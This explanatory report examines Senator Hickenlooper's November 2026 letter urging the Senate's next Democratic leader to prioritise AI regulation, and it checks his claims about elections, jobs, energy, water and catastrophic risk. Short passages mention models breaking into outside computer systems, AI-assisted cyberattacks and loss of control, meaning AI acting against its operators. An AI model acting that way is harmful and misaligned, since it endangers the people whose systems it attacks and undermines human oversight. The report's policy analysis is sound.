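# Senator Hickenlooper's November 2026 letter on AI and the proposed Senate select committee

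## Who wrote the letter, to whom, and why in November 2026?

On November 19, 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to lead the incoming Democratic majority in the US Senate. He told them that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens to "upend every part of American life", that the Senate is acting too slowly, and that the winner should take office with a plan for regulating AI. He added that senators "should consider a Select Committee on AI", meaning a committee devoted to that subject (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026).

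Hickenlooper used the word "consider", which is weaker than the "proposes" in the Associated Press headline, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). He spends two sentences on the committee. He wants it to have "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology and sees it working alongside the existing committees, but he doesn't specify its size, lifespan or powers, or how it would be set up.

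### The author and the two candidates

Hickenlooper was mayor of Denver and then governor of Colorado before he entered the Senate in 2021. On November 3 he won a second term, which will be his last. He led his Republican opponent 61% to 35% on election night (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). AI was part of his regular work well before the letter. He sits on the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology business, and in the outgoing Congress he is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of its subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy.

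Some of the letter's language comes from an interview Hickenlooper gave *Fortune* at a business forum three days earlier, in which he called the election result "more of a to-do list, almost an audition". The letter calls the period before the 2028 presidential election a "two-year audition" in which Democrats must deliver on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety". In the interview he also approved of how fast the AI companies are moving and said he wanted American frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to be the best in the world, but he doubted that such systems need an unlimited ability to improve themselves.

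The letter is addressed to both Schumer and Van Hollen because on November 19 nobody knew which of them would be leader. Schumer had led the Senate's Democrats since 2017. On November 12 Van Hollen announced that he would run against him. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Van Hollen Challenges Schumer for Senate Majority Leader*, described this as the first contest for the post in decades. Schumer's critics thought him too ready to compromise and not forceful enough against President Donald Trump. The discontent came from more than one wing of the party. Radcliffe (2026), in *Chuck Schumer faces Senate majority challenge from Van Hollen*, reported that the progressive Bernie Sanders was among the critics and that several centrists had also declined to back Schumer. Schumer's allies defended him by pointing to the election he had just helped to win.

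The voters in this contest were the 56 members of the caucus, meaning the Democratic senators and the independents who sit with them, so the winner needed 29 votes. Frank and Scribner (2026), in *Colorado senators dodge Schumer question*, counted 13 public endorsements for Schumer and four for Van Hollen, who said that he had more than ten. Well over half the caucus had therefore not publicly endorsed anyone, including Hickenlooper and Colorado's other senator, Michael Bennet. Bennet had helped to delay the vote until December so that members could debate direction first. Hickenlooper similarly called for "an open discussion within our caucus."

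Hickenlooper had promised his vote to neither candidate, and he wrote to both of them in public less than two weeks before they needed it. He was plainly using what leverage he had, although he did not say that his vote depended on their answers. He credited Schumer's leadership for the size of the majority, then asked for a leadership team with "the right agenda and determination", a phrase that either man's supporters could read as praise. Schumer won the secret ballot on December 1, as MPR News reported in *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

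### Was he right about the election?

Hickenlooper makes two factual claims about the midterms, and both hold up.

The first is that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats". Before the election Republicans had 53 seats and the Democratic caucus 47. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) shows that by the next morning Democrats had taken seven Republican seats, in Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina and Texas. Mississippi followed on November 11 and Alaska on November 17. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) put the new caucus at 56. Two days later the wording was still "could", probably because of Alaska. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the result there was still unofficial, that the state aimed to certify it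 on November 25, and that the Justice Department was appealing after a judge threw out its suit over certification.

The second claim is that Democrats had just won in "places like Kansas, Mississippi, and Texas", where they had not won Senate races in decades. The previous Democratic wins were Lloyd Bentsen's in Texas in 1988, John Stennis's in Mississippi in 1982, and one in Kansas in 1932. The Texas win was more secure than the Mississippi one. James Talarico won Texas by about 12 points with roughly nine-tenths of the vote counted, while Scott Colom led in Mississippi by little more than 2,500 votes six days after the election, according to *Colom vs. Hyde-Smith* (Skinner, 2026).

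### What a majority leader controls, and what 56 seats allow

Hickenlooper writes that the next majority leader will play "an outsized role" on AI. That role would come mainly from controlling the order of business on the Senate floor, where all 100 senators debate and vote. By long custom, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader before any other senator who wants to speak. The leader uses that priority to move that the Senate take up one bill before another, and to offer amendments before anyone else can. The Constitution does not mention the post, and its holder cannot order a colleague to vote a certain way or a committee to finish a bill.

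A bill with real support can still fail if congressional leaders never schedule a vote on it. In September 2026, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had an AI bill ready and were pressing leaders to hold a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A leader also has a large say in which of the party's senators sit on each committee, which would matter for a new committee.

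Senate committees hold hearings, conduct investigations, and draft and amend bills before they reach the floor. Each of the 16 permanent committees, called standing committees, has a jurisdiction, the set of subjects on which it may receive bills and hold inquiries. Senators set most of these jurisdictions in the 1970s, and AI falls under several of them. Commerce handles science and consumer technology, Judiciary handles copyright and antitrust, Armed Services handles military uses, and Banking handles export controls. This division came up in Hickenlooper's *Fortune* interview. The Banking Committee had asked Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in December. Hickenlooper had questions about sharing technology with China, but he does not sit on Banking.

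The Senate sets up a select committee for a single subject, often for a limited time. The committee has the powers set out in the resolution that creates it, which may include handling bills. The Select Committee on Intelligence, for example, handles bills and has existed since 1976. A joint committee has members from both the Senate and the House of Representatives, and the House has to agree to it. The Senate could create the select committee Hickenlooper proposes on its own.

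Control of the committees is also a new majority's quickest gain. Democrats will chair them from January 2027. Committees can investigate without the president's signature, and they can issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents.

Legislation is much harder because senators may debate most business for as long as they like, so a minority can filibuster a bill, prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. To end debate through a process called cloture, 16 senators sign a petition, and the Senate usually votes on it two days later. If 60 of the 100 senators agree, debate can continue for at most 30 more hours. The motion to take up a bill can usually be filibustered too, so a contested bill may need 60 votes twice.

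Fifty-six votes is four short of the 60 needed for cloture, so the 44 Republicans can block an AI bill if they vote together. Trump could also veto a bill that got past them, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected "stiff opposition" from an administration with a hands-off policy on AI. The exceptions to the 60-vote rule do not help much here. A simple majority can end debate on nominations and pass certain budget bills, but rules of conduct for AI companies would mostly not qualify as budget matters. Democrats could also use their majority to weaken the 60-vote threshold itself, as they did for most nominations in 2013, but Hickenlooper does not ask for that.

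The Senate can sometimes get sixty votes, even on matters close to AI. In the week after the election, senators voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would speed up approval of energy projects and make data centers, the warehouses of servers that run AI, pay for the grid upgrades that serve them. Hickenlooper backs the bill, and Gioino reported that Trump endorsed it.

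### AI in the midterm campaign

Data centers were also the most visible AI issue in the 2026 campaign. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline", the Republican incumbent, who had taken $4.5 million in AI money, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political groups favoring faster AI development spent heavily but struggled to turn the money into wins.

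NBC News exit polls found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that 76% opposed a new data center in their own community. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) cite both figures in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, an opinion piece in favor of public hearings. CBS News, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), similarly reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters and that big majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one nearby. Because the two networks have long drawn on a shared exit poll, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate polls would provide. CBS also noted that data centers were not the most crucial issue of the election.

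It is harder to tell whether AI won seats for Democrats. CBS reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but that was close to inevitable when about three-quarters of voters opposed them and Democrats had a very good year. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. *Newsweek*, which had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This suggests that their position hurt them only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, against 1.97 for Democrats, so almost any group of defeated Republicans would lean that way.

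The exit polls also measured opinion on data centers, while the item on Hickenlooper's list of priorities is AI safety. He mentions energy bills and water, which are data-center complaints, but opposing a nearby data center doesn't imply a view on how the government should regulate frontier models. The closest thing to evidence on the wider question is a series of Pew Research Center surveys, which Hickok and Rotenberg also cite. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2026, 52% were, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Among adults under 35, the concerned share rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Hickenlooper therefore has good evidence when he tells the candidates that people are worried. His stronger claim, that Americans are "desperately looking to Washington for leadership" on AI, goes beyond what any of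 these polls show.

By November 6, after the election but before Hickenlooper wrote his letter, Democrats were planning a large number of bills on AI systems and data-center development for the new Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Associated Press's report on the letter described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to get guardrails in place quickly.

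## What does the letter warn of, and does the evidence support it?

Hickenlooper argues that AI should be at the center of the leadership race. He warns that AI threatens to change every part of American life, that some of the consequences could be "profound and irreversible", and that each day without Senate action brings the dangers closer. He argues that Democrats should pick a majority leader with a plan because the next leader will have an outsized say in whether the Senate acts.

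Most of the letter's urgency comes from the word "irreversible". Congress loses little by waiting for better evidence about a harm it can undo later, but if it can't undo the harm, waiting may lose it the only chance of prevention. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to act early against an engineered pandemic, and a much weaker reason to act early on electricity bills. Hickenlooper doesn't sort his warnings by whether the harm can be undone. He also assumes that Senate action would reduce the dangers, which depends on what the Senate passes. The last step in his argument matters only if Schumer and Van Hollen would handle AI differently. He never claims that they would, and asks to hear their plans.

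The letter openly mixes public need with party advantage. Its warnings concern young people looking for work, families paying energy bills and farmers short of water, while the "two-year audition" is about Democrats. Hickenlooper doesn't define the audition's three priorities, though energy bills clearly belong under affordability and catastrophic incidents under AI safety. His case for the select committee ends with the hope of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Such appeals are unsurprising in a letter to two Democrats about a Democratic contest, and they don't affect whether the warnings are true. They might make Republicans less willing to help, and any AI bill that has to clear 60 votes will need some Republican support.

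Hickenlooper devotes one sentence to the benefits of AI, accepting that it could help solve "our greatest challenges" and bring breakthroughs in medicine, agriculture and other fields. He doesn't weigh those benefits against the risks, or consider that a rule that delays a dangerous model might also delay a useful drug.

### Entry-level jobs

Hickenlooper states as fact that "AI is removing the first rung of the traditional career ladder", and writes that this is why young people are worried. He was more careful eight months earlier, when he and a bipartisan group of senators asked federal statistical agencies for better data on AI and work. Their letter, published in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Demand Better Data on AI Workforce Impact* (2026), described the existing research as "an uncertain picture", with some of it pointing to disruption and some to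 job growth.

The best evidence for his November claim is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations into five groups by how far a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could automate their tasks.

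Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, but there would have been 110 if employment had grown as it did in the least exposed groups. The study's headline figure of 19% is how far 89 falls short of 110, though it is easy to misread as a 19% fall in jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

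The details fit Hickenlooper's metaphor fairly well. The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals and resignations. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the written-down knowledge new graduates bring, and worse at what people learn through practice.

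However, they found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

The researchers say they cannot settle whether AI caused the gap for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the results, lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging to some extent before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which leans toward bigger firms, than in national surveys.

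They answer some of the rival explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had roughly returned to their relative position before the pandemic, so the later decline is more than the unwinding of a pandemic hiring boom. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

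Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. A job's exposure to AI and its suitability for working from home each seemed to predict a fall in early-career hiring when considered alone. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two effects, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, partly with data from Lambert and Schindler, and still found a gap.

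This disagreement is hard to resolve because the same jobs tend to score high on both measures. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), an article on French data, reported that the more remote work an occupation involves, the easier it is to automate. An employer who stops hiring junior analysts may do so because AI can write the reports, because it is difficult to train a 23-year-old over video calls, or for both reasons.

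The French data come from a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France, the country's central bank, published on October 8, 2026. They found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This looks more like people changing jobs less often, which is bad for anyone trying to enter the labor market, than like firms shedding staff. Economists at the French Treasury concluded in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies could not yet determine AI's total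 effect on employment, partly because firms' use of it was still modest.

Canada provides the strongest evidence against Hickenlooper's claim. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) used Statistics Canada's monthly labor force survey to compare jobs that AI might replace, jobs that it might assist, and jobs with little exposure to it. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment of people aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5%, half the rate for those aged 30 to 49. But youth employment grew at statistically similar rates in all three kinds of job, so exposure to AI did not predict which young workers fell behind. In November 2026, MoneySense reported that another Statistics Canada study had found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

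The Canadian and American results conflict less than they seem to. Mehdi and Frenette's young group includes teenagers, and their most replaceable jobs include shop sales as well as software engineering, so a drop in graduate hiring could easily fail to show up in the average. In coding jobs alone, they found that the number of workers under 30 had stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 had grown, which resembles the Stanford pattern. The Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work, relative to others, than they used to, while the rate at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal for the two groups. But it found that unemployment risk in the exposed occupations began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

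"Removing" is therefore too strong. American and French employers have cut back on hiring young people into jobs that AI can do, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. Hickenlooper's March wording was closer to the evidence, although the American gap has widened since.

### Energy bills

Hickenlooper writes that families "are worried about their energy bills climbing". He doesn't explicitly blame AI, but the sentence comes between one about AI and jobs and one about data centers and water, so most readers will assume he means AI.

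Data centers do use a lot of electricity. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024), which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced for the Department of Energy, estimated that they used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Those figures cover all data centers, including the many that store photographs or run bank websites.

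Higher demand can raise or lower household bills. A utility has large fixed costs for its poles, wires and substations, and a big new customer can help pay for them, which lowers everyone else's share. But if the utility has to build new equipment for that customer, or if power plants are scarce, everyone may pay more.

Nationally, the first effect seems to have been larger until recently. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser and colleagues, 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew fastest. It attributed much of the rise in other states to spending on local grids, natural gas prices and, in California, wildfires. The data end before most of the AI construction boom, so the result could be different for 2025 or 2026.

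Electricity costs have been a much bigger problem in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. In most of its territory, the price rose more than ninefold between the auction for the year beginning in June 2024 and the next year's auction. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent watchdog, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the later auction. Utilities pass much of that cost on to their customers, including those who live nowhere near a data center.

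These costs also show a limit of the permitting bill that Hickenlooper supports. Gioino reported that Hickenlooper expects the bill to make data centers pay in full for the new lines and substations they need, which would spare households that cost. But the bill would not by itself protect households from higher electricity prices if they and data centers are competing for power from the same scarce plants.

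### Water

Hickenlooper writes that farmers fear data centers will drain water supplies that are already limited. Nationally, data centers use very little water compared with farms. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, mostly for cooling. The US Geological Survey put irrigation withdrawals at about 118 billion gallons a day in 2015, so farmers withdraw as much in less than four hours as data centers consume on site in a year. This comparison slightly understates data centers' relative use, because some irrigation water flows back into rivers and aquifers. The power plants that supply data centers consumed much more, about 211 billion gallons in 2023, which is about two days of irrigation withdrawals.

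Low national water use does not help a farmer whose own watershed is short of water. In the peer-reviewed study *The Environmental Footprint of Data Centers in the United States*, Siddik, Shehabi and Marston (2021) found that moderately or highly stressed watersheds supply about a fifth of data centers' direct water use. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total water use.

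The risk a new data center poses to nearby farms depends on where its water comes from and how it cools its servers. Operators can cut water use sharply by cooling with air or recirculating the same liquid, but this often takes more electricity, so addressing the farmers' complaint about water can worsen the families' complaint about electricity. Hickenlooper is right that farmers in some dry places have cause for concern, but the evidence does not support a general claim that data centers are draining the country's farm water.

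### A catastrophic incident

Hickenlooper's most serious warning is that a catastrophic incident "in the short term" becomes more likely as models become more capable. He attributes this warning to unnamed "AI experts" and doesn't say what would count as catastrophic or how long the short term is.

Prominent experts do say such things. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, published a paper warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities. Gioino reported that Alan Chan, a lead coauthor, said valid safety mechanisms were not in place. The paper's warning is a version of the worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Hickenlooper made a similar point in his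 Fortune interview, describing machines "reinventing themselves" outside the areas they are meant to stay in.

The evidence is most concrete for cyberattacks, because attackers already use AI. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. Both results are a year old and come from models that developers have since surpassed, so they understate what attackers can do now. They are evidence of break-ins and hacking skill, but the likelihood of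 a much larger attack, such as one that shuts down hospitals or a regional power grid, is a matter of judgment.

For biological weapons, researchers have to rely on tests and forecasts. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which Bengio chaired and more than 30 governments and international organizations backed. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect a model to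 do this before 2030, but one had already done so by April 2025.

A laboratory trial gave a less alarming result. The nonprofit Active Site had 153 people with little biology experience attempt tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that very few people in either group completed the core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Apparently, at least for beginners, knowing how to troubleshoot an experiment on paper is not enough to do it in a lab. The trial is weaker evidence about people with some training, or about the stronger models of late 2026.

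Experts disagree most about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and that nobody can stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, AI systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, and experts differed widely on how likely it was. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread through society slowly enough for people to keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They disagree with Hinton and Bengio partly about how quickly AI systems' abilities give them power over the real world, which laboratory tests of models cannot settle.

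Hickenlooper says only that the risk grows as models improve, and the evidence on cyberattacks and the biology experts' forecasts support that claim reasonably well. Neither shows that a catastrophe is likely in the next year or two, but even a small yearly chance of 100,000 deaths justifies precautions. The experts in the biorisk survey thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%.

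### Wealth, war, blackouts and terrorism

The letter also briefly warns of "even more massive concentrations of wealth and extreme inequality" and of the risks of war, blackouts and acts of terror. Hickenlooper gives no evidence for any of these dangers.

Federal Reserve figures show that the richest 1% of households already hold roughly 30% of the country's wealth. AI's future contribution to that concentration is a forecast, and it depends partly on how much AI adds to the economy. Fortune (2026) reported that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's models produce far lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity than Brynjolfsson's. Small gains could still go mostly to the rich, but the change would be less dramatic than Hickenlooper describes.

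The warning about blackouts has more data behind it than the other warnings. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their backup supplies almost simultaneously, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, found that operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. Nobody lost power, but the same failure among larger data centers would be harder to manage. The separate possibility of a blackout caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack is a forecast.

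The warning about terrorism rests on the same tests and forecasts as the one about biological weapons. The warning about war is the most speculative on the list. Hickenlooper doesn't say whether he means autonomous weapons, a crisis with China over AI, or something else, so there is no specific claim to check.

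## Has the Senate been slow to act on AI?

The Senate has been slow to act on frontier models. By the time Hickenlooper wrote, more than three years had passed since Schumer first brought technology executives to the Capitol to discuss AI, and Congress had still not passed a law requiring developers to test their most capable models or keep them under control. The Senate has done better on narrower subjects than Hickenlooper implies, and it has passed some AI bills without objection.

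Both parties share the blame. Hickenlooper complains of "two years of unchecked chaos", which covers only the period since Trump returned to office. Democrats controlled the Senate for the four years before that under Majority Leader Schumer, who had made AI a personal priority since 2023.

### The Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Schumer announced that he would bring experts directly to senators. He recruited a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds. That autumn they held nine "AI Insight Forums" and invited the whole Senate. Jalonick (2024) reported in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's Sundar Pichai were among the almost two dozen executives, advocates and skeptics at the first forum. Later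 forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security, with guests from unions, universities and civil rights groups as well as companies.

At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and said afterwards that "every single person raised their hand." The guests did not have to agree on the harder questions of which rules to write and who should enforce them, which have held up legislation since.

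The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. It recommended new transparency requirements for AI products, studies of AI's effect on jobs, and emergency spending on research and on ways to test AI for potential harms. Jalonick described the spending as at least $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap's goal was to reach at least $32 billion a year for AI work outside defense as soon as possible. It took that figure from an earlier national commission.

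The roadmap contained no bills. The four senators who wrote it left the standing committees to work out which of its recommendations could pass. On the day it came out, the Rules Committee voted on three election bills, which would have banned deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections, required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, and created voluntary guidelines for state election offices. Schumer called them among the Senate's "highest priorities" for the year, but none became law. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported "little follow up" on the roadmap's spending plan.

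### Did the closed doors matter?

The forums were private. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open them, now call the secrecy a "consequential mistake". They argue that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators, while the press and the public could not check what the executives told them. They complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record, and that the roadmap said little about guardrails and mentioned data centers once. They also point out that the commission on the September 11 attacks held public hearings, although its subject was national security.

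Schumer defended the forums' privacy by arguing that senators had a lot to learn and would learn more without cameras. In an ordinary hearing, each senator gets about five minutes, and many use the time to make a speech. He also presented the forums as an addition to the committees' public hearings, and his office published written statements from participants. The format helped two Democrats and two Republicans agree on a long list of recommendations, though that is easier than agreeing on a law.

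Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that secrecy contributed to the failure of the bills, because without public hearings few people understood the proposals or the need for them. This is doubtful, because senators who worked in public also failed to get their proposals into law. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held public hearings on AI in a Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, starting with testimony from OpenAI's Sam Altman, and published a framework for licensing advanced models that September. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The stronger objection to secrecy is that it was unfair, since companies with a great deal of money at stake could make claims to senators that their critics had no chance to rebut.

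### What the Senate has passed

The Senate's clearest success is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill without objection in February 2025, and Trump signed it in May. The Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, in July 2024. The House let that version lapse, and the Senate passed a new version in January 2026.

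The House has been the obstacle on other subjects too. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package on children's online safety, which then stalled in the House. In October 2025 the Senate put a provision in its annual defense bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. Negotiators for the two chambers dropped the provision in December.

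The bills that easily passed the Senate deal with harms voters already recognize, and they place few duties on the companies developing frontier models. Bills that would regulate those companies directly have done much worse.

Three years is not especially long for a law of that kind. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament gave its final approval nearly three years later. But the Europeans had a specific proposal to debate throughout. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) found dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, but no safety bill with enough support to pass.

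### September 2026

The Senate had its best opportunity to act on AI two months before Hickenlooper's letter. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that companies disclosed their models had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.

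*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

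Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said that without an agreement between the parties, his committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

That same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single objection can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

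Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". He had a point about haste, because Warner was asking senators to pass the bill without the usual committee review, before it had a number. Lau and colleagues report that Republicans blocked a second AI safety bill that month in the same way.

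Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they had introduced in September 2025. Senators had had a year to read it, so the haste objection does not apply to it. The bill would set up an Energy Department program to test the most advanced AI systems for risks such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. He and Blumenthal wrote in their letter to congressional leaders, which Solender obtained, that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They did not get their vote before the election.

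Schumer, then minority leader, responded to the same events by requesting a classified briefing for all senators. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, lists his questions for the administration: how officials test frontier models before release, how they keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how they would defend hospitals, water systems and power grids against cyberattacks that use AI. The questions were reasonable, especially since the administration had not published its testing framework. But Schumer proposed no new bill in his announcement, and said only that Congress might need to act if the administration did not.

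### Overlapping committees

AI falls under several standing committees, which can slow a bill down. Under their rival proposals, Hawley and Blumenthal would give the work to the Energy Department and Warner would give it to the Commerce Department. The two departments answer to different Senate committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, argued in September that Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

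The roadmap's history partly supports Hickenlooper. Schumer's group spent almost a year on AI as a whole, then split its recommendations among committees that had other priorities. No committee was responsible for the entire roadmap.

But overlap between committees explains little of the failure in September 2026. The most promising talks included the chair of the committee that would handle the bill and the majority leader, who could have given it floor time. Thune and Klobuchar had already gotten a similar bill through the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress. The two parties had not reached an agreement, and dividing the work more clearly among committees would not have produced one.

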